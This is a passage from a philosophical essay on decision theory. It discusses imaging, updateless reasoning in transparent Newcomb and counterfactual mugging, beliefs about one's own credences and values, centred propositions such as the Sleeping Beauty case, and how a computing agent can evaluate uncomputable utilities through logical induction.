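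### Imaging and austerity

To use a causal rule with propositions alone, an agent needs the probability that a state would hold if she performed an act, as distinct from its probability given that she performs it. If P<sub>A</sub>(S) is the probability that S would be true if A were, the causal value of A is

Σ P<sub>A</sub>(S) U(A ∧ S),

where the sum runs over the states. Herrmann reports that Joyce obtains these probabilities by an operation called imaging, which gives a causal theory that does not depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

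Conditioning on A discards the possibilities in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging on A moves the probability of each possibility in which A is false to the possibilities most like it in which A is true. In Newcomb's problem, imaging on taking one box moves the probability of "I take both boxes and the opaque one is full" to "I take one box and the opaque one is full", because the contents are the same in both.

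| | Probability | Given that you take one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, and it is full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, and it is empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, opaque one full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, opaque one empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging values one box at $500,000. Doing the same for both boxes gives $501,000, so the causal rule again favours both by $1,000.

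Herrmann does not count Joyce's imaging as a "genuine" counterfactual, because it applies only to events with positive probability. It respects austerity in this example, since every row of the table describes something you think possible. But it cannot help an agent that is certain of taking the five, because that agent gives every other option probability zero. Imaging also requires a judgement about which possibilities are most alike, which the agent's probabilities and desirabilities do not supply. This judgement is an addition to the framework, though it can be the agent's own opinion about how the world works.

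A predictor you are certain is infallible creates a harder problem. "I take one box and it is empty" is then ⊥, even though taking one box is still possible. Imaging on taking one box should move the probability of "both boxes, opaque one empty" to "one box, and it is empty", but in an austere algebra it can only go to "one box, and it is full". One box is then worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000, so imaging gives the evidential answer. A causal theorist who still wants to recommend both boxes has to evaluate a combination you think impossible. Giving the act positive probability is therefore not enough to guarantee austerity.

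The reply in the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* concedes that some causal theories in this framework may violate a strong version of austerity. It adds that they are still more austere than Savage's theory, which is true because they need far fewer impossible combinations.

### When the agent already knows the answer

The commenter whose question prompted that reply was more worried about transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. In both problems, how well an agent does depends on what it would have done in a situation it may know is not actual.

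*Coherent Care* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the small one always contains money. A powerful and honest predictor called Omega considers what you would do if you saw the large box full, and fills it only if you would then leave the small box. Suppose the boxes contain the same amounts as before. If you see the large box full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 and leaving the small one gets you $1,000,000, so both the evidential and the causal rule recommend taking both. But Omega never fills the large box for people who would follow that recommendation, so they get $1,000, while people who would leave the small box get $1,000,000.

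Counterfactual mugging has the same structure as a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can choose to show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's best strategy is to state his true belief, and he reasons well about Alice. Alice will play only once and has drawn a low card.

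| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice shows low cards, Bob can infer from her silence that her card is high, so before the draw she would like to commit to silence. Once she has seen that her card is low, showing it costs nothing and hiding it costs her 25 cents. "My card is high" is now ⊥, so austerity removes the only case in which silence would have helped her.

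Under updateless decision theory, an agent should do whatever it would earlier have wanted to commit to doing. By this rule, Alice should stay silent, and you should leave the small box in transparent Newcomb. The commenter asked whether an austere agent would instead get $1,000 the first time, and then learn to change its decision procedure to do better in similar cases. The commenter called the result "something like son-of-CDT". Son-of-CDT is the procedure that a causal decision theorist would choose to switch to.

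This seems the right description of what an austere agent can do. The agent can think the proposition "From now on I will leave the small box" possible, and the proposition is very good news before the next round. But an agent that learns this way loses almost $1,000,000 on the first round, and Alice has no second round. An agent that understands the rules in advance can do better by committing itself then, if it has a way to.

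### Advising an agent and designing one

One could answer that no rule is mistaken here, because asking which act is best differs from asking which policy is best. *Coherent Care* reports, from conversation, that Herrmann holds a view like this. Demski rejects it. He distinguishes three ways to think about decision theory, which he calls the advice, design and naturalist stances.

On the advice stance, a theorist tells someone how to proceed when she faces a choice, which consists of her current beliefs and values and the acts available to her. On the design stance, a theorist builds a decision procedure that takes beliefs, values and available acts as input and returns an act. A decision problem then specifies what happens for each procedure one might put into it. The problem can use the procedure more than once, as when Omega works out what you would do on seeing a full box.

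The design stance shows that some decision procedures do not fit some problems. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, smoking itself is harmless, and people enjoy it. An agent who follows the causal procedure smokes. If she knows this about herself, her smoking is no evidence that she has the gene, because she would smoke with or without it. She therefore cannot believe that the correlation between smoking and cancer applies to her own choice. An adviser would accept the problem, because a person could coherently have the beliefs it describes, but a designer who gave the agent the causal procedure would find that those beliefs did not match the facts.

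Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a procedure when they match, and thinks it unfair to criticise a procedure for its choices when its beliefs do not. He quotes Lewis, who held the opposite view that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational because they lack self-knowledge. This is reasonable for advice, since real people often do not know what they will do. But a theory for agents who meet the richness requirement also has to cover those who do know.

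Calibration also brings back the problem of acts with probability zero. An agent whose beliefs match the facts gives probability zero to any act its procedure will not choose, so Jeffrey's formula cannot evaluate the alternatives. Besides the trembling hand, Demski suggests requiring calibration only for propositions other than acts, and for probabilities conditional on acts. This keeps the alternatives in the model, but only by exempting the agent's beliefs about its own acts from a standard that its other beliefs must meet, whereas richness requires the same attitudes to acts as to other propositions.

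His main reason for rejecting the peaceful division between acts and policies is the naturalist stance that decision theory describes the agents we observe. On this view, an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and good advice should not set those decisions against one another. When Alice shows her low card, she saves 25 cents, but the same habit would cost her an extra 75 cents if she had drawn a high one. Someone who cares only about the actual outcome can reply that there is no Alice with a high card to be harmed. Demski leaves room for this reply in a tentative proposal, on which an agent may care about what happens in the actual world and so refuse to make sacrifices for the sake of other possible worlds.

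### Whether the designer stands outside

A designer who compares procedures can be an agent inside the world, choosing which program to install. She can represent the choices and their effects in her own algebra and give each choice a positive probability. In Newcomb's problem, under both rules, she should install a program that takes one box if the predictor examines the program after she installs it, because her choice then affects what he puts in the box.

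A running program is in a different position from its designer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that to try different agents in a problem, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. They say making this division is most of the work. The agent cannot observe how the rest of the world depends on what fills the hole. They see an extreme form of this approach in work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who define an agent's intelligence through a designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. A theory that required the program to choose by consulting the designer's comparison would rely on an outside viewpoint.

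*Coherent Care* acknowledges that its view is "not thoroughly subjectivist", because its decision problems contain objective probabilities. Demski does not consider this a defect, since some subject still has to imagine the problems. This is a fair defence of using the design stance to test theories, because a test can use facts that the agent lacks.

Updateless decision theory requires more than a test, because the agent itself must choose by its earlier probabilities. Alice once had those probabilities, so using them doesn't require a view from outside the world. But she has to keep using them after learning that her card is low, which austerity forbids. Demski suggests that an agent could keep its earlier probabilities alongside its current ones. It would then need a principled way to choose the starting point, including which mathematical truths it should already have known. The agent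 must also have foreseen the situation, as Alice could because she knew the rules before she drew her card. An agent has no earlier probabilities about a game it had never imagined.

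## Propositions about one's own beliefs, values and location

An agent that keeps its earlier probabilities alongside its current ones has beliefs about its own beliefs. Richness requires a model to include these beliefs, along with the agent's beliefs about its own values and about where and when it is. A Boolean algebra can contain any proposition, so the Jeffrey–Bolker theory can include all of them. But Bolker's axioms do not connect the proposition "I am 40 per cent sure of rain" with the agent's actually being 40 per cent sure of rain. The modeller has to add that connection, which is not always possible.

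### Beliefs about later beliefs

An agent's credence in something is the probability she gives to it. Herrmann explains that, in a model with possible worlds, the proposition "my credence in rain will be 0.4" is the set of worlds in which the agent has that credence at the time in question. The agent can combine this proposition with others in the usual way.

Take the walker who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain and texts her neighbour, who answers only half the time.

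| Her later credence in rain | Probability that this happens and it rains | Probability that this happens and it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the neighbour reports rain) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 (no answer) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 (the neighbour reports dry weather) | 0 | 0.3 |

Each row is a proposition about her own beliefs, and each has a desirability.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that an agent should defer to her later credences. As *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) sets out his principle of reflection, her probability for A, on the supposition that she will later give A the probability r, must be r:

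P(A | my later credence in A is r) = r.

The walker satisfies this version of reflection. For instance, given that her credence will be 0.4, the probability of rain is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Herrmann modelled his account of control on the averaging version of reflection, which follows from this one.

Exact later credences can raise the same difficulty as exact positions on a dial. If the neighbour sent a photograph of the sky, the walker might end up with any credence between 0 and 1, and "my credence will be 0.6314" might then be ⊥. She can still apply the principle to ranges. Given that her later credence will be between 0.6 and 0.7, her present probability should also be in that range.

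The Reflection principle is unreasonable for someone who expects to think badly later. A guest who knows that four glasses of wine will make her sure she can drive safely should not be sure of it now.

Propositions about present beliefs raise a different problem. Suppose the walker always knows her own credences, and her credence in rain is 0.4. Then "my credence in rain is now 0.4" has probability 1, so in Bolker's algebra it is ⊤, and "my credence in rain is now 0.7" is ⊥. She therefore cannot consider how good it would be to be more confident of rain now. This matters little unless something in the world depends on what she believes.

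### A lamp that depends on a credence

Suppose a scanner measures how confident the walker is at noon that a certain lamp will light. It then lights the lamp if her credence is below one half, and otherwise leaves it dark. Let L be the proposition that the lamp lights. It would be natural to assume three things about her:

- *coherence*: her credences obey the laws of probability;
- *self-knowledge*: she is certain what her credence in L is;
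- *knowledge of the set-up*: she is certain that L is true exactly when her credence in L is below one half.

These cannot all hold if she has a definite credence in L. If her credence is below one half, she is certain that it is, and therefore certain that the lamp will light, so her credence must be 1. If her credence is one half or more, she is certain of that too, and therefore certain that the lamp will stay dark, so her credence must be 0.

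A spectator does not have this difficulty. If he knows that the walker's credence is 0.3, he can be certain that the lamp will light. But if the walker adopted his certainty, the lamp would stay dark. So the spectator can hold a correct and complete opinion about the lamp that the walker cannot.

Bolker's theorem still holds here because it does not assume self-knowledge. The walker can give L a probability of 0.6. Since she knows how the scanner works, she must then also assign 0.6 to "my credence in L is below one half", which is false. She is coherent but wrong about her own credence. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even gross ignorance of one's own beliefs need not expose one to sure loss, meaning a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If that is right, the usual argument that rational agents must know their own minds is no reason to reject this solution.

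She need not be badly wrong. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a program whose credences eventually satisfy almost all of the three assumptions. It learns to recognise any pattern in its own credences that it can describe efficiently, with an error that shrinks towards zero. For a sentence like L, its credence ends up so close to one half that it cannot tell whether it is above or below. It therefore gives a probability of about 50 per cent to its credence being below one half, and so about the same probability to L. It could be practically certain that its credence was between 0.49 and 0.51, and unsure only of the later decimal places.

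The contradiction also depends on the scanner being perfectly exact. If it made small errors, the chance that the lamp lights could fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as the walker's credence rises past one half. Some credence would then equal the chance, and she could hold it, know that she holds it and be right about the odds. Herrmann, replying to a reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, calls such values "epistemic fixed points". He allows that we may have to model credences differently where none exists. A person is unlikely to encounter an error-free scanner, but a program that stores its credences as numbers could easily encounter another program that reads them exactly.

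If the scanner measured tomorrow's credence, the walker would have to violate reflection. Given that her credence in L will be 0.3 tomorrow, she should now be certain of L, and given that it will be 0.7, she should be certain that L is false. No value of r satisfies the principle, because her later credence helps determine whether the lamp lights, as well as indicating what she will have learned.

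A similar problem can arise without any machine. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a language that can describe its own sentences and contains a sentence λ provably equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". Suppose we add the principle that anyone who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it.

1. If the agent is certain of λ, then by the principle she is certain that she is certain of it.
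2. She is also certain that if she is certain of λ, λ is false. So she is certain that λ is false.
3. Nobody coherent is certain both of λ and of its negation, so she is not certain of λ.
4. But that is what λ states, so we have proved λ. The theory makes her certain of whatever it proves, so she is certain of λ after all.

The paper adds that the principle may still be true of some agents. The contradiction comes from making it an axiom, because the agent must then be certain of the principle itself. She can therefore always be certain of her own certainties, as long as she is not required to be certain that she always is.

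Bolker's algebra can leave λ out. Its only operations are "not", "and" and "or", so it need not contain "I am certain of A" for every A that it contains. Leaving λ out keeps the mathematics consistent but does not resolve the lamp example, because the lamp is an ordinary object that the walker can see and think about.

### Beliefs about what is good

It is tempting to say that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If we measure desirability from 0 to 1 and write Å for the proposition that A is good, this means that

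U(A) = P(Å).

David Lewis argued in 1988 that decision theory rules out the view that believing something to be good necessarily brings a desire for it. Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson point out in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that "good" can also mean "satisfies my considered desires". Lewis's argument therefore matters for any agent that has beliefs about its own values.

The simplest version, which Lewis published in 1996, assumes that learning A does not change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance. Before the agent learns A, the desirability of A is P(Å), the probability that A is good. Afterwards it is P(Å | A). Invariance therefore requires that P(Å) = P(Å | A), so the truth of A can never be evidence about whether A is good.

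An agent cannot keep to this as she learns. Suppose the walker thinks it 50 per cent likely that her town will close its high street to cars, and 50 per cent likely that closing it would be good, and neither proposition is evidence for the other. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A reliable friend tells her that at least one of the propositions is true, which leaves three combinations, each with a probability of 1/3. The probability that closing the street is good is now 2/3, but its probability given that the town closes the street is still 1/2, so she can no longer satisfy both Invariance and the equation.

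Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance is false in Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey keeps the desirability of ⊤ constant, usually at zero, and the desirability of A approaches that of ⊤ as an agent becomes surer of A. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that nobody desires what he already has.

How much this reply achieves depends on the scale. In the walker's original table, taking the umbrella is worth 5, leaving it is worth 4, and ⊤ is worth 4.5. If we set the value of ⊤ to zero, taking the umbrella is worth 0.5. Once she learns that she will take it, "I take the umbrella" is no longer news and is worth 0, so Invariance fails. If we instead keep the values of the outcomes fixed, the value of ⊤ rises from 4.5 to 5 when she learns this. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 both before and after, because learning that she will take it changes none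 of the probabilities conditional on her taking it. So Invariance holds on this scale, and Lewis's argument goes through.

Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that Invariance fails because Jeffrey sets the value of ⊤ at zero, and that one could let this value vary instead. They regard the numbers as only a way of representing an ordering. Their reply is therefore a good defence of the view that desirability is news value, but anyone who takes desirability to measure how good things would be, on a fixed scale, still has to answer Lewis.

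Lewis also argued that his opponents must accept Invariance, because a possibility that settles everything also settles what is good, so we can value it without consulting our own opinions. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. By that standard the case is excellent, however unlikely we think the standard is to be correct. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a possibility would have to include a claim about its own goodness. They describe a framework, due to Bradley and Christian List, that avoids this by pairing each set of ordinary facts with a set of facts about how good those facts are. In this framework, one can say that closing the street is good, but not that it is good that closing the street is good.

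This restriction matters for Herrmann's purposes because people do wonder whether their values are good ones to have, and richness would require including those thoughts. One could add further levels, each containing judgements about the level below, without including any proposition that is a judgement about itself.

In any case, the equation fails for a simpler reason, which is that desirabilities can exceed 1 and probabilities cannot. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard, and you are 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and just as sure about Bob. The equation then gives saving each of them a desirability of 0.95. If saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, its desirability is about 1.9, which cannot be a probability. With six friends in the water, saving all of them would be about six times as desirable as saving one, so you could be at most about 17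 per cent sure that saving any one of them would be good.

Broome had proposed a thesis that allows for degrees. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that things are good to degree i. Then

U(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A),

so an agent desires A as much as she expects things to be good if A is true. This follows from Jeffrey's formula, but it creates a puzzle. Learning A does not change the probabilities conditional on A, so the right-hand side should stay the same, although on Jeffrey's scale the desirability of A changes.

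Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the content of Gᵢ must change. On the scale with ⊤ at zero, "things are good to degree 0.5" is at first true in just the cases where the walker takes her umbrella. After she learns that she will take it, those cases are worth 0, and the sentence is true in none of them. Which cases the sentence picks out therefore depends on her present attitudes. Strictly speaking, Gᵢ is a rule that yields a proposition once we know her desirabilities, which is awkward for a theory whose only objects are propositions. A fixed scale would keep the content of Gᵢ constant but bring back Invariance.

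### "Today" and "I"

Words such as "today" and "I" also pick out different things depending on who uses them and when. Suppose the walker has a fever and wakes up confused on both Monday and Tuesday. She has a reliable account of the whole week, which includes both awakenings and records that it rains only on Tuesday. She can know everything in it and still not know whether to take her umbrella, because she does not know whether today is Tuesday. Similarly, a patient who has lost his memory could read accurate biographies of everyone in the hospital without learning which one is his.

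Spohn (2017) says in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* that most philosophers accept that self-locating beliefs do not reduce to beliefs about what the world is like. Schwarz lists several who disagree, including Robert Stalnaker, Ofra Magidor, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. He thinks they have it backwards, because what we learn from our senses is always self-locating. When he looks up, he learns that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but not his name, the date or where on the globe he is.

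These beliefs are usually modelled with centred propositions, which are sets of possible worlds, each paired with a time and, if necessary, a person. Suppose the account of the week is smudged, so the walker does not know whether the rain falls on Monday or Tuesday.

| | Today is Monday | Today is Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| It rains only on Monday | rain today | dry today |
| It rains only on Tuesday | dry today | rain today |

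The truth of "it rains on Tuesday" depends only on which world is actual. The truth of "today is Tuesday" depends only on what day it is, and the truth of "it is raining today" depends on both. All three propositions belong to one Boolean algebra, so Jeffrey's formula applies to them as before. Lewis thought that decision theory would change "very little" if we adopted centred propositions, whose truth can depend on the agent's location in a world as well as on the world itself. Spohn comments that Lewis was almost right.

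The main change concerns learning. On Sunday the walker is certain that it is Sunday, so "today is Monday" has probability zero and, in Bolker's algebra, is ⊥. The next morning she is certain that it is Monday. She cannot have learned this by conditioning, because conditioning on evidence never raises a probability from zero. Reflection, the principle that current beliefs should match expected future beliefs, also fails. In Schwarz's example, he sees dark clouds and expects that he will soon believe, correctly, that it is raining, but this gives him no reason to believe that it is raining now.

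One rule that Schwarz considers shifts propositions in time before conditioning on the evidence:

P₂(A) = P₁(+A | +E).

Here P₁ and P₂ are the agent's earlier and later credences, E is what she learns, and +A is the proposition that A will be true the next time she receives information. On Sunday the walker is certain that tomorrow is Monday, so on Monday she becomes certain that today is Monday. The proposition she needed, that tomorrow is Monday, was already in Sunday's algebra.

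### The envelope case

This rule requires a single next moment. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a commenter describes a case where the agent cannot tell which moment she has reached. On each of seven days, she wakes up and chooses between two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other empty. The experimenter then erases her memory of the day. On the first day he places the money at random, and on every later day he puts it in the envelope she did not pick the day before. She has no coin or other source of randomness, and she collects her winnings at the end.

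The commenter asks what credence she should give to "today the money is in envelope 1". She seems to have no reason to favour either envelope, which suggests 1/2. She would then expect to win $50 a day, or $350 in all. But she wakes in the same state of mind every morning, so she presumably chooses the same envelope every time. She has an even chance of winning on the first day and no chance after that, so she wins $50 on average. If she concludes that the money is probably in envelope 2 and starts choosing that one, the same thing happens with the envelopes reversed.

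The commenter infers from this that no credence would be right. "Today the money is in envelope 1" can be true on one day and false on another within a single run of the experiment, so it is not an event in that experiment and has no probability.

Herrmann answers that richness requires only that the model include whatever credence the agent actually has. He would give "today" a precise meaning before studying which credences make sense. He recommends the time-indexed updating in Hild's *Auto-Epistemology and Updating* (1998), to which one could add centred worlds. He accepts that reasonable people may disagree about what the agent's attitudes should then be.

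Centred propositions do describe the case coherently. Suppose the agent is sure that she chooses the same envelope every day, thinks she is equally likely to choose either one, and thinks today is equally likely to be any of the seven days. Given that she chooses envelope 1 today, the money is in it only if today is the first day and the random placement put the money there, which has probability 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. Given that she chooses envelope 2, the probability that the money is in envelope 1 is 13/14. Her overall credence in "today the money is in envelope 1" is the average of these, which is 1/2.

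The $350 figure is wrong because it uses the credence of 1/2 as the chance of winning whichever envelope she chooses, not because the credence itself is wrong. Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of winning given the choice, which is 1/14, so either choice is worth $100 × 1/14, or about $7.14. Over seven days that comes to $50.

| How she chooses | Chance of winning on a day selected at random | Average total |
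|---|---|---|
| The same envelope every day | 1/14 | $50 |
| By tossing a coin each day | 1/2 | $350 |
| Alternating between the envelopes | 13/14 | $650 |

She would win the $350 by tossing a coin, but the experiment does not allow that, and alternating her choices would require her to remember what she did the day before. A causal rule makes her choice as unstable here as it was with the two boxes and the predictor, because her earlier choice takes the place of the predictor.

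Herrmann's reply did not persuade the commenter, who objected that centred worlds describe a different experiment from the one stated. The argument uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she is woken only on Monday. If it lands tails, she is woken on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. How confident should she be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads?

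In the centred model, if the coin lands tails, one awakening is on Monday and the other is on Tuesday. "There is an awakening on Monday" is true at both, so its probability given tails is 1. This matches her knowledge that a Monday awakening is certain, and it holds even if, given tails, she thinks today is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday. The commenter uses those equal probabilities to calculate that the probability of at least one Monday awakening, given tails, is 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4, which wrongly treats the days of the two awakenings as independent.

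The commenter has a better point about choice. The average of $50 follows from the rules of the experiment and the proposition "I choose envelope 1 every day", which does not mention today. The agent could therefore compare ways of choosing without any credence about what day it is. But her credence about today depended on treating the seven days as equally likely. *Against Self-Location* (2024) doubts that rationality requires this. We cannot show by experiment that such a principle leads to true beliefs, so it would have to be a priori, and the paper questions whether it is.

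The Sleeping Beauty problem gives some support to these doubts. Spohn defends 1/3, while Schwarz thinks 1/2 is the most plausible answer if rationality constrains how beliefs change over time. We can state both answers using centred propositions, but they do not determine which is correct.

Still, banning "today" from the algebra, as the commenter recommends, would be a mistake. The walker with the fever knows that it rains on Tuesday, but to decide about her umbrella she also has to consider whether today is Tuesday. A model without "today" leaves out the belief her choice depends on.

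### Whether a centre needs a map

The standard definition of centred propositions starts with every possible world and every time in it, then marks one point as "now", like an arrow on a map reading "you are here". The map without the arrow represents Nagel's world without a centre. So although centred propositions look like a device for describing the world from within, they seem to add the agent's perspective to the view from nowhere.

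Spohn's version of the map assumes less. His worlds are sequences of states, which can be as coarse as the possible results of throwing a die. His model has two kinds of time, the agent's "now" and the time at which events happen. He describes both as in a way subjective, because they represent only what the agent thinks possible, and she could be wrong about the structure of time. On this reading, the map is part of the agent's own view of the world and is compatible with austerity.

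Schwarz goes further and prefers to call a centred world a maximally specific property, or a way a thing might be, rather than a universe with a marker. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory fits this view well, since it can begin with propositions such as "it is raining here now" without mentioning pairs of worlds and times. Bolker's axioms apply to these propositions just as they apply to "it rains in Paris on 3 May". Stone's theorem then supplies points for the algebra, which are centred because the propositions are. A mathematician can therefore recover centred worlds afterwards, as with utilities on worlds.

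This works for an agent at a single moment. To relate her beliefs at different moments, we also need an operation that turns "tomorrow is Monday" into "today is Monday". "Not", "and" and "or" do not provide it. Spohn defines his version by numbering the times and adding to the number, so he relies on this operation. An agent who keeps track of time could manage with less, because she already has beliefs about tomorrow and can treat them as beliefs about today when tomorrow comes.

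The agent with the envelopes cannot simply shift her earlier beliefs, because when she wakes up she does not know which ones to shift or by how many days. She has to consider all seven days together and ask which of them today might be. To do that she needs a description of the whole week, which the experimenter gave her before it began.

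## What a computing agent can evaluate

The agent with the envelopes could read her description of seven days to the end, but nobody could finish reading a description of an endless future. Demski's second argument against reductive utility, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, starts from this fact. Reductive utility requires an agent's utility to be a computable function of complete worlds, and Demski argues that this requirement excludes some preferences that are easy to state.

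### The button

Suppose that an infinite string of 0s and 1s describes each world by answering every basic question about it in turn. A utility function is computable if some program, given a world and a margin of error, always halts and prints a number within that margin of the world's utility. The program can read only finitely many digits before it halts, so it prints the same number for any two worlds that agree on those digits. Their utilities can therefore differ by at most twice the margin. This makes a computable utility function continuous, meaning that worlds that agree on enough initial digits have nearly the same utility.

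Demski's counterexample is a button that you can press on any day. Your utility is 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. No program can compute this utility to within 1 from the digits of a world, where the nth digit is 1 if you press the button on day n and 0 otherwise. Given the world 000…, in which you never press the button, such a program would read finitely many digits, say a thousand, and print a number near −10. Given a world in which you first press the button on day 1,001, it would read the same thousand zeros and print the same number, although the right answer is 10.

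Describing worlds differently does not easily solve the problem. We could add a digit at the front that is 1 if you ever press the button, and the program would need to read only that digit. But the string with a 1 at the front and zeros forever after would describe no world, and you couldn't tell this from any finite part of it. Reductive utility also takes worlds to consist of basic physical facts, such as the position of a particle, and the new digit isn't one.

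A believer in reductive utility might be glad to exclude the button, because it leads to the procrastination paradox. On any given day you lose nothing by waiting one more day to press it, but if you always wait, you lose everything. The review beneath Demski's essay expresses doubt that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and recommends properly understanding the computable ones first. But the preference is ordinary, and has the same form as hoping that people will eradicate a disease one day, however long it takes. It becomes uncomputable only if the future has no end, since a program could read through any finite history.

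### Expectations without a computable utility

On Demski's alternative, the agent needs only to update her expectations as the days pass. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button and 2<sup>−(n+1)</sup> to first pressing it on day n, so 1/4 to day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on. After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total prior probability of 2<sup>−(n+1)</sup>, and "never" still has 1/2. The chance that she will ever press the button is then

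2<sup>−(n+1)</sup> / (1/2 + 2<sup>−(n+1)</sup>) = 1 / (1 + 2<sup>n</sup>).

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

She can compute every number in the table without knowing which world she is in. These values still come from a utility function on worlds, which is 10 if she ever presses the button and −10 if she never does, but no program can compute that function. If she gave "never" a probability of zero, a function equal to 10 in every world would fit her attitudes equally well, because they determine the utility function only up to sets of probability zero. A program can compute that constant function.

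As Demski notes, this agent would press the button immediately, since pressing it is worth 10 and waiting a day is worth −3.3. Her prior therefore describes her poorly, because it gave pressing on the first day a probability of only 1/4. The table makes more sense as a forecast of someone else's actions. Demski offers it only to show how an agent can coherently update preferences of this kind, and does not claim that it solves the puzzle about predicting oneself.

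### A button connected to a random program

The review replies with an example involving another button. Someone writes a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each digit, stopping when the program is complete, and then runs it. If the program halts, the button goes down at that moment. Otherwise it never goes down.

We can compute the probability that the button goes down within n steps. We run for n steps every program that the machine could have read in that time, then add up the probabilities of those that have halted. A program ℓ digits long has probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. But no program can compute the probability that the button ever goes down. It is the sum of the probabilities of all programs that ever halt, known as Chaitin's constant, or Ω.

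Ω cannot be computed to arbitrary accuracy, because that would let us tell whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. For example, if we knew Ω to within 2<sup>−20</sup>, we could run all programs side by side until those that had halted accounted for all but less than 2<sup>−20</sup> of Ω. Any program of 20 digits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because if it did, its probability would push the total above Ω.

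If the agent again gets 10 when the button goes down and −10 when it never does, her expected value is 20Ω − 10. She can run programs to get better and better lower bounds on this number, but she cannot tell in general how close they are. If she can swap the button for a fixed payment, she will eventually find out if the button is worth more than the payment, but she might calculate forever if it is worth less.

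The example shows that an agent with computable beliefs about each day and very simple values can still have uncomputable expectations. Assigning utility to events instead of worlds doesn't guarantee that she can evaluate the events. Demski's essay does not answer the review's question of how often an uncomputable utility function goes with expectations that are all computable.

But it does happen, as the first button shows. Computable expectations cover every case that computable utilities cover, and some others, though not the random program. Suppose worlds are infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and an agent's utility function and probabilities are both computable. A program can then find a number of digits that is enough to estimate the utility of every world to the accuracy she wants, and average over the finitely many ways those digits could go. It can therefore compute her expectations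 for any event that has positive probability and concerns finitely many digits.

She could also make her expectations computable by giving up Bolker's continuity axiom. The laws of probability for finitely many propositions require only that "the button goes down some day" be at least as probable as "it goes down by day n", for every n, so she could keep her beliefs about each day and give "some day" a probability of 1. Like the gambler who staked everything on heads, she would then have an expectation that did not come from anything she expected to happen by any particular time. Logical induction, which Demski prefers to Bolker's axioms, permits such beliefs.

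### Logical induction

A person can be uncertain about a fact even when she has all the evidence she needs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a computer program that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Someone who knows the program may still not know its output because she has not done the calculation. She can reduce this uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything new.

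Garrabrant and colleagues treat such an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. If the agent gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 on some day, anyone may buy its share from her or sell it to her for 50 cents that day. A slow process proves theorems one by one, and she has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive. Her prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. The criterion considers only traders whose strategies a program can compute in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

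Suppose that, for large n, the agent always pays 15 cents for a share worth $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell her one share for each digit. He would collect 15 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, so he would gain an average of 5 cents per digit, and his total gain would grow without limit. To prevent this, her price must approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. She reaches this sensible probability long before anyone has calculated the digits.

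The criterion weakens an older one, which requires that a rational agent's betting rates not allow any set of bets that is sure to lose her money. An agent who has not noticed that two sentences contradict each other fails the older criterion, but she can meet the weaker one if efficient traders cannot find and exploit enough such mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets the weaker criterion and prove that its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit.

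An agent's probabilities for sentences also give her expectations. Suppose the language can define a quantity X between 0 and 1, and the agent gives "X is above 0" a probability of 0.9, "X is above 0.25" 0.7, "X is above 0.5" 0.4 and "X is above 0.75" 0.2. The average of the four, 0.55, is a rough estimate of X, and more closely spaced thresholds give a better one. If X is 1 when she ever presses the button and 0 when she never does, its expectation is her probability for "I press the button some day", which she can assign without checking infinitely many days.

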